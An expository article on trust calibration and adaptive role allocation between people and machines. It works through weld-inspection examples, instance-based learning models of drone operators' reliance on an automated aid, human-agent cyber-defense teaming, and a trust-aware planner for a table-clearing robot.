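# Trust calibration and adaptive role allocation in human-machine teams: cases from defense, healthcare and driving

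## Trust, reliance and the division of work between people and machines

A human-machine team is one or more people and one or more machines whose actions together determine how a shared task turns out. Examples include a pilot flying with an autopilot, a radiologist reading scans with the help of software, and a driver whose car steers itself for part of the trip. Whoever sets up such a team must decide how far the person should rely on the machine and which of them should do which part of the work. Researchers in human factors, the study of people working with equipment, discuss the first question under the heading of trust and the second under role allocation (function allocation in older texts).

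People can trust automation too much or too little. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 research review by Lee and See, describes an Airbus A320 whose pilots trusted the autopilot and did not take manual control even as it crashed the aircraft. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in after an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. By contrast, some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost any benefit from them.

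### Trust and reliance

Lee and See defined trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable, meaning they have something to lose. The agent can be a person or a machine. Trust is not needed if either condition is missing. For example, someone who checks every sum by hand does not need to trust the calculator.

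Earlier writers had used "trust" to mean an expectation, a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, or the state of being at risk. The second definition, published by the management researchers Mayer, Davis and Schoorman in 1995, was the most widely used when Lee and See wrote. Lee and See organized these meanings using a framework from the social psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions shape behavior. They classified trust as an attitude and reliance, the observable act of following a machine or leaving a task to it, as a behavior.

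Whether an operator relies on a machine depends on more than her trust in it. A chemical plant operator who has seen an automatic controller hold the pressure steady for a month (a belief) may feel confident that it will continue to do so (trust), decide to switch it on for the night shift (an intention), and then switch it on (reliance). But she may also trust the controller and leave it off, because an emergency gives her no time to engage it, because setting it up takes more effort than it saves, or because she trusts her own manual control more. She may also use a controller she doubts because she is busy responding to five alarms.

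A machine's trustworthiness is how well it performs, both in general and in the case at hand. Trust calibration means adjusting trust to match trustworthiness, and the term also refers to how closely the two match. Overtrust is more trust than the machine's performance warrants, and undertrust, which Lee and See call "distrust", is less trust than it warrants.

Lee and See added two finer measures, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how much trust changes when the machine's capability changes. A person who trusts a machine that is right 60% of the time about as much as one that is right 95% of the time has poor resolution. Specificity is how much trust attaches to a particular function of the machine, or to a particular moment, rather than to the machine as a whole. A driver with specific trust lets the car steer on a dry highway but takes the wheel in snow.

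People base their trust in a machine on what they know of its performance (what it has done), its process (how it works) and its purpose (why its designers built it). Lee and See noted that trust with only one of these bases can be quite volatile. For example, someone who knows only a machine's track record has no other reason to trust it after a failure.

### Misuse, disuse and automation bias

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley set out the field's usual terms for inappropriate reliance on machines. Misuse is relying on a machine too much, as when a person stops monitoring it properly or lets its output bias a decision. Disuse is neglecting or underusing a machine. They also described abuse, in which designers and managers automate functions without due regard for the effect on human performance, leaving the operator with whatever tasks were not automated.

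False alarms are a common cause of disuse. Parasuraman and Riley traced many of them to designers who set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the danger is. Suppose that an alarm catches 95% of faults and goes off by mistake in 5% of the hours without a fault, and that a fault occurs in one hour out of a thousand. In a thousand hours, the alarm will sound about 50 times by mistake and about once for a fault. An operator can reasonably learn from this to ignore the alarm, but will then probably ignore it when there is a fault.

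Automation bias is accepting a machine's output instead of checking it oneself, including when the output is wrong. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* describes users as deferring to the system even when contradictory evidence is available to them. A person with this bias may act on a false alert, or may miss a fault because the machine gave no alert. The bias is hard to avoid partly because checking takes effort and seldom changes the result when the machine is usually right. Overtrust makes the bias more likely, but a tired or hurried person can show it without trusting the machine much.

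### Trust that fits the case

An inspector looks at photographs of welds and decides whether each one shows a crack. A software aid gives its own verdict on every photograph. The aid is right on 80% of the clear images and 50% of the blurred ones, the inspector is right on 70% of both, and half of the images are blurred. (These figures are invented too.) The inspector can follow the aid always, never, or only on one kind of image:

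| What the inspector does | Right on clear images | Right on blurred images | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works alone | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Always follows the aid | 80% | 50% | 65% |
| Follows the aid only on clear images | 80% | 70% | 75% |
| Follows the aid only on blurred images | 70% | 50% | 60% |

The aid is right on 65% of all images. An inspector who knows this figure has trust that matches the aid's average performance. She decides to work without the aid and scores 70%, but she could score five points higher if she knew when the aid is good, which is what Lee and See meant by specificity.

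Under the rule that scores 75%, the inspector trusts the aid on clear images and disregards it on blurred ones. The rule also divides the work, since the aid decides the clear images and the inspector decides the rest. In this sense, calibrating trust and allocating roles are two ways of describing the same problem.

The rule works only if the inspector can tell clear images from blurred ones. If she misclassifies a share *e* of each kind, her score falls to 75 − 15*e* percent. At one mistake in three, she is back at 70%, no better than working alone. This is the reason for transparency cues, which indicate how reliable the machine is likely to be in a given case, such as a warning that the image is blurred or a confidence figure beside the verdict.

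Calibrating trust can also bring no benefit. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a research review by the US National Academies, cites conflicting experimental results in which calibrated trust alone did not ensure better performance. One possible explanation is that calibration makes no difference when the person and the machine do well and badly on the same cases. If the inspector were exactly as accurate as the aid, at 80% on clear images and 50% on blurred ones, every row of the table would come to 65%. The review also notes that relying on a machine that performs worse than the person can be sensible if it frees the person's attention for something more important.

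### From fixed lists to adaptive roles

Engineers were dividing work between people and machines well before psychologists asked about trust. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on air navigation and traffic control that included eleven statements comparing the abilities of people and machines. According to the list, people were better at detecting faint light or sound, perceiving patterns, improvising, storing large amounts of information for long periods, reasoning inductively, and exercising judgment. Machines were better at responding quickly and forcefully, doing repetitive routine tasks, storing information briefly and then erasing it completely, reasoning deductively (including computation), and doing many things at once. *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011) examines the list's history.

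Fitts and his coauthors were more careful than a designer who applies their list literally and automates every function that machines perform better. They warned that "we cannot foresee what machines can be built to do in the future", and machines took over long-term storage, which they had credited to people, decades ago.

Later critics objected that the list leaves out fatigue, learning and the organization around the operator, and that it doesn't account for tasks that both people and machines do well or that neither does well. In 2002, Sidney Dekker and David Woods rejected the whole approach, arguing that people and computers have no fixed strengths to compare because automating a task changes the human's job and creates new human strengths and weaknesses. De Winter and Dodou defended the list as a theory of how designers allocate tasks, arguing that performance is the main reason to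 automate.

Both sides have a point, because the list can predict roughly which functions designers will automate and still be a poor guide to how a particular team should split its cases. Taken literally, for example, the list would give the weld inspector the whole task because she outperforms the aid on average, 70% to 65%. The team would then lose the five percentage points it gains from sharing the task.

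Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, started from the premise that automation changes human activity and does not merely take it over. They divided work into four stages: acquiring information, analyzing it, deciding, and carrying out the decision. Each stage can have its own level of automation, so designs are not limited to a single choice between person and machine. For decisions, the machine offers no help at the lowest level. At higher levels, it suggests an action and waits for approval, then acts unless the person vetoes the action in time. At the highest level, it acts without regard to the person.

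The weld software could, for example, sharpen every photograph automatically, mark suspicious spots, and leave the verdict entirely to the inspector. When choosing the levels of automation, a designer first considers the effects on the person, including mental workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and loss of skill. The designer then considers reliability and the consequences of a wrong action.

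A designer can still fix all these levels in advance, but role allocation is adaptive if it changes during the work. The systems engineer William Rouse recalled the reasoning behind adaptive allocation, which was that a task need not belong strictly to one performer when, in many situations, either could do it acceptably. An adaptive scheme needs a signal, such as the operator's workload or the quality of the incoming images, and someone or something with the authority to make the switch. *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (Patton, 2023) distinguishes static automation, which is always present, from dynamic automation, whose presence is controlled by another party, typically the human. The machine can also start a switch through deferral, in which it passes a case to a person instead of deciding it. In a takeover, a person takes control from a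 machine that is acting.

There is less evidence on adaptive schemes than the enthusiasm for them would suggest. De Winter and Dodou observed that the newer, finer-grained models of allocation tend to cover one narrow application each, and that researchers have evaluated many of them only in the laboratory. In *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming*, a review of 133 papers on people working with autonomous agents, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) argued that roles keep changing during teamwork whether or not anyone planned it, and that many studies do not explicitly address adaptability.

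### States, rewards and hidden facts

Much of the work on adaptive machines uses the mathematics of sequential decisions, whose terms can be illustrated by extending the weld example. Suppose the blur comes from a lens that fogs over, and the software must choose what to do with each photograph. The state is the situation that matters for the choice, here whether the lens is clear or fogged. The actions are to give a verdict, pass the photograph to the inspector, or wipe the lens. The reward is a number that scores the result, here 1 for a correct verdict from the software or the inspector and 0 otherwise. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each state.

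The best policy is the one with the highest total reward over time, and it may not choose the best action for the next photograph. Suppose the lens stays fogged until the software wipes it, and one photograph goes by without a verdict during the wipe. With a fogged lens, the best immediate action is to pass the photograph on, for an expected reward of 0.7. Wiping brings no reward on that turn, so a policy that counts only the next photograph never includes it. After a wipe, however, the software's own verdicts bring 0.8 each, which is 0.1 more than passing the photographs on. This gain makes up for the lost 0.7 after seven photographs, if the lens stays clear that long.

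A designer who knows all these numbers can have a computer calculate the best policy in advance, which is called planning. If the numbers are unknown, the software can use reinforcement learning to learn a policy from the reward by trial and error. It tries the actions in each state, keeps a running estimate of the total reward that follows each one, and shifts toward the actions with the highest estimates. This takes many trials, some with bad outcomes, and the resulting policy is fitted to the reward as the designer wrote it, so it doesn't account for anything the designer left out.

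Often part of the state is hidden. Suppose the software cannot observe the fog directly and has only a sensor that reads "sharp" on 90% of clear images and 20% of blurred ones. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a model for planning in such conditions. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action. The planner assigns a probability to each possible state and updates these probabilities, together called its belief, after every observation.

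If clear and blurred images are equally likely at the start, a "sharp" reading raises the probability that the image is clear to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.10), or about 82%. The software's expected accuracy is then about 74.5%, better than the inspector's 70%, so the software should decide. After a "blurred" reading, the probability of a clear image is only 11% and the software's expected accuracy is 53%, so the inspector should decide. The software should take the decision only when the probability of a clear image is above two thirds. Over all images, this rule is right 72.5% of the time, halfway between the accuracy of the inspector alone and that of a perfect sorting of the images. A machine can't observe a person's trust directly, just as it can't observe whether an image is clear, but a planner can infer trust from what the person does.

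### Three theories of teaming

In *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming*, Chen, Yoon and colleagues (2025) surveyed the field and named three theories as its main ones. Instance-based learning theory holds that people make decisions by recalling what they did in similar situations and how it turned out. In human-in-the-loop reinforcement learning, people help train the system by providing demonstrations, feedback or rewards. Interdependence theory concerns how team members relate when what one can do or gain depends on what another does.

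Chen and colleagues scored human-in-the-loop reinforcement learning, instance-based learning and interdependence theory on six factors. They ranked reinforcement learning first on decision-making efficiency, instance-based learning first on adaptability, and interdependence theory first on task allocation. They based the scores on their own judgment, not on an experiment. The three are also probably not competing alternatives. An instance-based model predicts what a person will do, whereas reinforcement learning produces a policy for the machine. A designer could well want both, along with an analysis of how the task makes the person and the machine depend on each other.

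Chen and colleagues found that studies using instance-based learning often lack empirical validation, that human-in-the-loop methods have had little testing in changing real-world environments, and that work on interdependence still lacks a mathematical foundation for designing autonomous teams.

### Measuring trust and measuring reliance

Questionnaires measure trust and records of behavior measure reliance, and the two can disagree badly. In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) had 17 active-duty military aviators complete four trials of a simulated flying job with several simultaneous subtasks, each of which they could leave to automation. The automation was 70% reliable in one condition and 90% in the other. The aviators answered questionnaires about their general propensity to trust technology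 and their trust in this automation. The researchers also recorded how long each aviator kept the automation on, how often they engaged it unprompted, and how often they engaged it when prompted.

The aviators' general propensity to trust predicted their trust in the automation, but neither predicted how much they used it, whereas circumstances did. They delegated more in subtasks that kept changing, such as tracking and resource management, and followed prompts more often when their workload was high. A 10% increase in use was associated with a gain of 1.06 points in task score. A sample of 17 could easily miss a modest link between trust and use, so the study alone would be weak evidence.

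Patton and Wickens (2024) reviewed the literature in *The relationship of trust and dependence* and found that the correlation across people between trust and dependence, their word for reliance, was quite low on average. *In the Rough*, a study of passengers in a self-driving golf cart, found little to no convergence among several techniques for assessing trust.

These findings don't rule out an effect of trust on reliance. Correlations across people compare more trusting people with less trusting ones, so they can't show whether a person relies on a machine more as her own trust in it grows.

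Many studies avoid the disagreement by treating reliance on a machine, or compliance with it, as trust, as the National Academies committee observed. A researcher who does this will credit trust with effects that workload or haste produced. The rate of reliance also doesn't show whether the reliance was appropriate. An inspector who follows the weld aid only on clear images and a colleague who follows it only on blurred ones both rely on it half the time, but the inspector is right on 75% of the photographs and the colleague on 60%. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to count reliance separately for cases where the aid was right and cases where it was wrong.

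## Drone image search: modeling an operator's trust with instance-based learning

*Cognitive Mechanisms for Calibrating Trust and Reliance on Automation*, by Blaha, Lebiere and colleagues, describes an image-search task for drone operators. The researchers counted reliance on an automated aid separately for when the aid was right and when it was wrong. They also built a computer model that faces the same choices as the operators. The model has no variable for trust. It stores what happened each time it used the aid and draws on those memories for later choices. If it behaves as people do, ordinary learning and memory may be enough to explain how people calibrate their trust.

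### The search task

The task runs in a software testbed called COBALT (COgnitive Behavioral AnaLytics Testbed). The operator selects a drone on a map and then pans across an overhead image to find a red circle. Before the image opens, she must choose between two arrows meant to point toward the circle. The automated arrow appears at once but is right on only 70% of trials and points to a random place on the rest. The "commander" arrow is always right but arrives five seconds late. If the operator follows a wrong automated arrow, it disappears when she reaches the false location, and she can then ask for the commander's arrow.

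Transparency cues help the operator decide whether to trust the automated arrow, which is wrong whenever its data are more than 24 hours old or come from a single sensor. One display shows only the age of the data, from 1 to 36 hours, and another shows only the number of sensors, from one to three. A third gives both in a sentence, and a fourth gives both in a graphic, with one circle per sensor and brighter circles for newer data. An operator who has worked out the rule can tell in advance whether the arrow will be right if she sees both facts, but she will sometimes misjudge it if she sees only one.

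Sixteen people completed 143 trials with each display, or 572 in all. Their data came from an earlier experiment by Fallon, Blaha and colleagues.

### Instances, activation and blending

The model uses instance-based learning theory, which Cleotilde Gonzalez, Javier Lerch and Christian Lebiere proposed in 2003 to explain how people make a sequence of decisions in which each affects the next. Its first application was a simulated water purification plant, where people had to allocate limited resources under time pressure. Nguyen, Phan and Gonzalez later restated the theory more precisely in *SpeedyIBL* (2021).

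An instance is a memory of a situation, a choice and its outcome. In COBALT, one instance might be "data 30 hours old; chose the automated arrow; the arrow was wrong and the search took 15 seconds". For a new decision, a person recalls similar instances, uses them to estimate how each option would turn out, and chooses the option with the best estimate. If nothing in memory is similar enough, the person uses a rule of thumb. The result of the decision is then added to memory. An instance-based learner stores the instances themselves and works out new estimates for each decision, unlike a reinforcement learner, which keeps running estimates.

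The equations for recall come from ACT-R, a computer simulation of human perception, memory and action that psychologists use to build models of particular tasks. Each instance has an activation *A*, which measures how readily it comes to mind:

*A* = ln(*t*₁⁻ᵈ + *t*₂⁻ᵈ + … + *t*ₙ⁻ᵈ) + noise

Here *t*₁ to *t*ₙ are the times since each of the person's encounters with this instance, and *d* is the rate of decay. Each encounter adds a term that shrinks over time, so frequent and recent experiences are easier to recall. The noise is a random number that makes recall vary from one moment to the next.

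The match score *M* adjusts activation for how well the memory fits the present case:

*M* = *A* + *MP* × (*S*₁ + *S*₂ + …)

Each *S* is the similarity between the remembered and the present value of one feature, such as the age of the data. It runs from 0 for identical values to −1 for the most different ones. *MP*, the mismatch penalty, sets how much a difference counts.

Match scores then determine the weight *P* of each instance, which is its share of the total over all the instances being compared:

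*P*ᵢ = e^(*M*ᵢ/τ) ÷ (e^(*M*₁/τ) + e^(*M*₂/τ) + …)

When the "temperature" τ is low, the best-matching memory gets nearly all the weight. Raising τ spreads the weight more evenly across the memories.

Finally, blending combines the remembered outcomes *v*ᵢ into a single expectation *V*, the value that makes this sum as small as possible:

*P*₁ × Sim(*V*, *v*₁)² + *P*₂ × Sim(*V*, *v*₂)² + …

Sim again measures similarity, here between outcomes. *V* is the value that differs least from the remembered outcomes, with heavily weighted memories counting for more. When outcomes are numbers and similarity decreases linearly with the difference between them, *V* is their weighted average, *P*₁*v*₁ + *P*₂*v*₂ + …, the form Nguyen and colleagues use.

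Suppose an operator has used the automated arrow three times. It failed one trial ago and four trials ago, in identical circumstances, and succeeded nine trials ago. If decay is 0.5, noise is zero, temperature is 1 and we ignore the features for now, each memory's weight before division is the sum inside the logarithm. That sum is 1/√1 + 1/√4 = 1.5 for the failure and 1/√9, or about 0.33, for the success. Counting a success as 1 and a failure as 0, the expected reliability is 0.33 / 1.83, or about 0.18. A plain count would give one in three, but the model's estimate is lower because the failures are more recent.

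If the operator then avoids the arrow for ten trials, the estimate rises to 0.29 without new evidence, because the recent failures lose strength faster than the old success.

Features also change the estimate. Suppose the success came with data 1 hour old and the failures with data 36 hours old, the two situations have a similarity of −1, and the mismatch penalty is 1. A mismatched memory then keeps only e⁻¹, or 37%, of its weight. The expected reliability is 0.38 with fresh data on the screen and 0.08 with 36-hour-old data. A transparency cue therefore acts in the model by determining which memories count most.

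Temperature matters as much. Modelers often set it to the noise parameter times √2, or about 0.35 at the usual noise setting of 0.25. At that temperature, the estimate of 0.18 in the first example falls to about 0.01 because the failure memory receives almost all the weight.

### How the model chooses

On each trial, the model blends its stored instances into an expected search time for the automated arrow and another for the commander's, and chooses the arrow with the shorter time. It then blends the instances again into an expected reliability, which determines whether it follows the arrow. At the end of the trial, it stores what happened as a new instance.

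Blaha, Lebiere and colleagues started the model with three memories. In one, the cues were at their best, the automated arrow was right, and the search took 3 seconds. In another, the cues were at their worst, the arrow was wrong, and the search took 15 seconds. In the third, the cues were average and the commander's arrow led to the target in 8 seconds.

These times give a rough idea of how much time good calibration can save in this task. An operator who always chose the automated arrow would need 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 15 = 6.6 seconds on average, and one who always waited for the commander would need 8. An operator who used the automated arrow only when it was right, and otherwise waited for the commander, would need 4.5. The automated arrow is faster on average whenever its chance of being right exceeds about 58%.

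The researchers left every parameter at its ACT-R default, with decay at 0.5, noise at 0.25 and the mismatch penalty at 1. Any match with human behavior is more convincing because they did not tune these parameters to produce it. However, they picked the three starting memories by hand.

### Predictive power

Blaha and colleagues scored the choices with two measures. Positive predictive power is how often the automated arrow was right when the operator chose it. Negative predictive power is how often the arrow would have been wrong when she chose the commander. An operator who tossed a coin would score 0.70 on the first and 0.30 on the second, because the arrow is right on 70% of trials whatever she does. These scores are the baselines for judging the results.

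Lebiere, Blaha and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation*, ran the model 20 times with each display. Its positive predictive power was 0.77 with age only, 0.79 with number only and 0.82 with both cues. Its negative predictive power was about 0.48 with either cue alone and 0.81 with both. (One sentence in the paper assigns the 0.48 to "Age and Text". This is a slip for age and number, to which the paper later gives 0.47 and 0.49.)

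Together with how often the model chose each kind of help, these scores determine how many of every 100 trials ended in each way:

| Choice and state of the automated arrow | Age only | Number only | Both cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the automated arrow, which was right | 55 | 53 | 67 |
| Chose the automated arrow, which was wrong | 17 | 14 | 15 |
| Chose the commander; the automated arrow was wrong | 13 | 16 | 15 |
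| Chose the commander; the automated arrow was right | 15 | 17 | 3 |

The second cue nearly eliminated needless requests to the commander, from 15 or 17 in 100 trials to 3. It did little to stop the model from following wrong arrows. Even with both cues on the screen, which together are enough to identify every failure, the model still chose the automated arrow on about half of the trials where it was wrong. Lebiere and colleagues took the rise in negative predictive power as a sign of much more accurate reliance on the commander. Reliance did become more accurate, but mostly because undertrust fell. A high negative predictive power means that an operator is usually right when she refuses the aid, but she may still accept it on many trials where it is wrong.

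People had higher negative predictive power than the model when they saw one cue, but the model matched them closely when there were two. People's negative predictive power was about as high as their positive predictive power with every display, and it was highest when they saw only the number of sensors. Blaha and colleagues suggested that people had carried over what they learned from one display to the next, whereas the model started afresh with each display.

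Later simulations fit this explanation. When Lebiere and colleagues let the model keep its memories from a two-cue display, its negative predictive power on the one-cue displays rose from 0.47 to 0.65 for age and from 0.49 to 0.74 for number. The reverse order hurt performance at first. A model trained with one cue accepted almost 60% of the wrong arrows when it had two, but after three blocks of practice with both cues, its negative predictive power reached 0.93. A designer might conclude that operators should train on the fuller display even if they will later work with a poorer one, but nobody has tested this on operators.

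Blaha and colleagues also scored decisions to follow or ignore the chosen arrow. People's negative predictive power fell to about 0.25 at this stage, meaning that when they asked for the automated arrow and then ignored it, it had been right about three times in four. The model's was similarly low, at 0.28 to 0.30.

### Why the reliability ratings came out too high

After each display, the participants estimated how often the automated arrow had been right. Their average ratings were 0.75 with age only, 0.74 with number only, 0.82 with both cues in text and 0.80 with the graphic. To get comparable figures from the model, the researchers blended its memories without specifying a situation, which gave 0.77, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.81 respectively. All eight figures are above the arrow's true accuracy of 0.70.

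A likely reason is that neither the people nor the model saw a fair sample. They chose the automated arrow more often when the cues were good, and on those trials it was right more than 70% of the time. The model's ratings are close to its positive predictive power of 0.77 to 0.82, which is why Lebiere and colleagues called them well calibrated. An estimate of 0.80 is about right for the trials on which the operator chose the arrow, but it would be too high for a supervisor deciding whether to remove the cues and use the arrow on every trial.

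### When failures come early

Lebiere and colleagues used the model to simulate attacks by someone who can make the aid fail only a limited number of times and wants to damage the operator's trust as much as possible. In one set of runs, they turned 10% of the otherwise correct automated arrows into failures throughout the session, which cut the aid's reliability from 70% to about 63%. In another, they concentrated the same number of failures in the first third of the session. They also tested giving the aid extra successes early on and, separately, making the commander's arrow fail early on. The table gives the percentage of trials on which the model chose the commander.

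| Simulated disruption | Age only | Number only | Both cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28 | 32 | 19 |
| Extra failures of the aid, spread out | 40 | 40 | 27 |
| Extra failures of the aid, early | 49 | 49 | 34 |
| Extra successes of the aid, early | 16 | 22 | 13 |
| Failures of the commander, early | 10 | 15 | 10 |

The model used the aid less when failures came early than when the same number were spread over the session. When the researchers concentrated the failures in the middle third instead, the results were much like those for spread-out failures, so the difference was due to the timing of the failures and not to their concentration alone.

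Early failures can have a lasting effect even though the model's old memories fade. At the start, the model has few memories of the aid, so each failure carries a lot of weight. A failure also leads the model to choose the commander, and while it does so it learns nothing new about the aid. By the middle of the session, the model has accumulated good memories of the aid, which reduce the effect of a failure.

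The last two rows concern overtrust. After early successes, the model kept using the aid in cases where it normally fails. Early failures by the commander increased use of the aid even more, although the aid had not improved. An attacker who wants an operator to depend on a faulty aid could therefore benefit from sabotaging the alternative without tampering with the aid.

The paper's text describes a significant fall in the model's reliability estimates after early failures of the aid, but its table of ratings lists them at 0.81 to 0.83, slightly above the figures without disruption. The table is plausible, since a model that uses the aid less, and mainly when the cues are good, will have a higher success rate with it. If the table is right, damage to an operator's trust could be evident in their choices but not in their answers to a questionnaire about reliability.

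These disruption results are all predictions from the model. Lebiere and colleagues left testing them on people to later experiments, although early outcomes also weighed more heavily than later ones in data from people working with a table-clearing robot.

### Driving an adaptive display

A model of this kind could run alongside a real operator. The software would record the cues she saw, her choices and their outcomes, and use these records as the model's memories. Before each trial, it could estimate how reliable she expects the aid to be and compare the estimate with the aid's actual reliability in that case.

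Given the search times above, a difference between the operator's estimate and the true figure matters only if the two fall on opposite sides of 58%. If she expects 80% and the true figure is 65%, she will correctly choose the aid. If the true figure is 20%, the display should warn her. A display that followed this rule would interrupt less than one that flagged every error in her estimate, so operators would have less reason to ignore it.

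Lebiere and colleagues proposed using their model to counter attacks on trust and to find the best amount of information to show. They noted that researchers had already fitted such models to individuals to send deceptive signals to computer attackers, weighing the benefit of each deception against the effort of rebuilding the attacker's trust after exposure. In *Toward Adaptive Trust Management for Human-automation Teaming*, Dong, Fang and colleagues suggested building an instance-based model into decision-support software for dispatchers who oversee fully automatic operations. The software would estimate whether a dispatcher's trust was well calibrated and respond during the work. This could matter most in an emergency, when the dispatcher has little time to weigh its advice.

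The model could be slow, because it uses its whole memory for every decision and that memory keeps growing. Nguyen and colleagues addressed this with a software library that does the calculations for many instances at once.

Adaptive cues can improve trust calibration without a model of memory. In *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, Kazuo Okamura and Seiji Yamada (2020) had 116 people inspect roads for potholes with a simulated drone. The drone's automatic inspection became less reliable in some weather, and participants decided whether to use it or inspect by hand. The software inferred overtrust or undertrust from these decisions and presented a cue to prompt the person to reconsider. These simple cues significantly improved calibration when people were overtrusting the drone.

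Okamura and Yamada's method works only after a person has made some poor choices, while an instance-based model could in principle predict such choices early enough to warn the person. Both infer trust from what the person did and saw, so either could misclassify a busy operator as a trusting one.

### An instance-based teammate in cyber defense

The same theory can also guide the machine's decisions. In *Turing-like Experiment in a Cyber Defense Game* (2024), researchers built an instance-based model to defend a simulated computer network and had people defend the same network through a game interface. The model and the people made similar decisions against two automated attackers.

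Du, Prébot and colleagues (2025) then paired such an agent with a person in *Experimental evaluation of cognitive agents for collaboration in human-autonomy cyber defense teams*. Participants played a network defense game with one of three automated partners. The "cognitive" partner chose its actions based on memories of past episodes, the "heuristic" partner followed hand-written rules, and the "random" partner acted at random. Teams with the cognitive partner defended the network best, and those with the random partner did worst.

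The cognitive partner adapted more to its human teammate's style than the heuristic partner did, but was less consistent and harder to predict. Participants rated both of these partners as more trustworthy and cooperative than the random partner. They also put in less effort when working with them, which the researchers thought could lead to over-reliance. The cognitive partner's adaptation is a mixed result for trust calibration, because a partner that keeps changing to suit a person gives them less chance to learn when it will fail.

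The experiment doesn't show whether human-like memory made the cognitive partner better. The three partners differed in skill as well as in how they made decisions, so the cognitive partner may have won simply because it played well. A fairer comparison would add an equally skilled partner that learned differently, such as by reinforcement learning.

There is some evidence that how an agent learns affects its behavior. In *Bounded Reasoning*, Aref, Wei and Mandayam (2026) had 80 people defend a six-node network against an automated attacker over 40 rounds and compared them with reinforcement-learning defenders. After a successful defense, people chose the same node again 27% to 36% of the time, depending on the version of the game. After a failure, they repeated their choice 8% to 13% of the time, less than the one in six expected by chance. The reinforcement-learning defenders showed no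 such pattern.

Instance-based learning would predict a difference in this direction, since a recent failure weighs heavily in the next estimate. So would a simple habit of staying after a win and switching after a loss, or a tendency to weigh losses more than gains. Aref and colleagues favored the last explanation, but their data can't distinguish among the three.

### Evidence outside the laboratory

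Critics of instance-based learning can point out that nearly all of this evidence comes from games and simulations. The work that Chen and colleagues faulted for lacking validation included a framework for deceiving computer attackers. Even so, researchers have compared instance-based models with human choices in tasks as different as simple two-option gambles and detecting phishing emails. The models use the same memory equations in all of these tasks, which gives the approach some support, but even a range of laboratory tasks can't replace a test at work.

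Blaha and colleagues left personality, organization and culture out of their model, although all three influence trust in Lee and See's account. The model still came close to human behavior. They acknowledged that this was not surprising, because the experiment held most of those influences constant. They left open whether the model would do as well in a less controlled setting.

More information may also help operators less than it helped the model. Aref and colleagues showed half their participants forecasts based on the attacker's likely moves. Average protection was 0.859 with the forecasts and 0.853 without them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the study was too small to rule out a modest benefit, and forecasts of an opponent's moves are less certain than the COBALT cues, which together predicted every failure of the aid.

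Perhaps COBALT differs most from real work in its feedback. A COBALT operator learns within seconds that an arrow was wrong, but a security analyst who dismisses an intrusion alert may find out months later, or never. The theory includes a way to credit a late outcome to the choices that led to it, but if no outcome arrives, the analyst's original expectation stays in memory uncorrected.

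## A table-clearing robot that plans around a person's trust

In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018) represented trust as a single hidden number and built a planner that chooses a robot's actions partly for their effect on that number. The instance-based model of the drone operator, by contrast, has no variable for trust.

In their task, a robot arm and a person clear three sealed water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table. The robot reaches for one object at a time, and the person either lets it proceed or steps in and moves the object herself. The team scores points for each object:

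| Outcome | Bottle | Fish can | Wine glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot succeeds | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Robot fails | 0 | −4 | −9 |
| Person steps in | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The robot could handle all five objects, but inexperienced participants often stopped it from moving the glass because they were afraid it would break.

### Trust as a number from 1 to 7

Whether a person steps in may depend on everything the robot has done so far. The number of possible histories grows too fast for a planner to consider them all, so the model replaces the history with a trust score θ between 1 and 7. It treats people with the same score as alike, however they arrived at it.

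After each object, the score changes according to a linear-Gaussian rule, meaning a straight-line formula plus normally distributed noise:

θ(new) = α × θ(old) + β + noise

The values of α and β depend on what just happened, such as a success with a bottle or a failure with the glass. Suppose, with invented values, α is 0.8 and β is 1.4 after a success, and α is 0.6 and β is 0.4 after a failure. A success then raises a score of 3 to 3.8 but a score of 6 only to 6.2. A failure lowers a score of 3 to 2.2 and a score of 6 to 4, so a trusting person loses more trust.

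Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues estimated the real values using usable data from 222 participants, who watched videos of the robot online and filled in a short trust questionnaire after every object. The robot always succeeded in one round of data collection and failed often in the other. Trust rose after successes and fell after failures, and it fell further among people who had trusted the robot more. When people stepped in, their trust stayed the same or fell slightly.

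### When a person steps in

The second part of the model turns trust into behavior. It uses the function S(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), which converts any number into a probability. The person's estimate *b* of the robot's chance of success with an object is

*b* = S(γθ + η)

where γ and η are fitted separately for each kind of object. The probability that she lets the robot proceed is

*P* = S(*b* × reward for success + (1 − *b*) × reward for failure)

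For the wine glass, a person who gives the robot a 50% chance expects 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 9 = −3 points. S(−3) is about 0.05, so she lets the robot proceed about 5% of the time. At 90%, she expects 1.8 points and lets it proceed about 86% of the time. The formula gives these probabilities of letting the robot proceed:

| Person's estimate of the robot's chance | Bottle | Fish can | Wine glass |
|---|---|---|---|
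| 50% | 62% | 27% | 5% |
| 75% | 68% | 62% | 50% |
| 90% | 71% | 80% | 86% |
| 100% | 73% | 88% | 95% |

Trust matters most for the glass, where a mistake loses many points. The bottle column shows a weakness of the formula. It predicts that even a person who is certain the robot will succeed stops it 27% of the time, because the formula makes her choices less consistent when fewer points are at stake.

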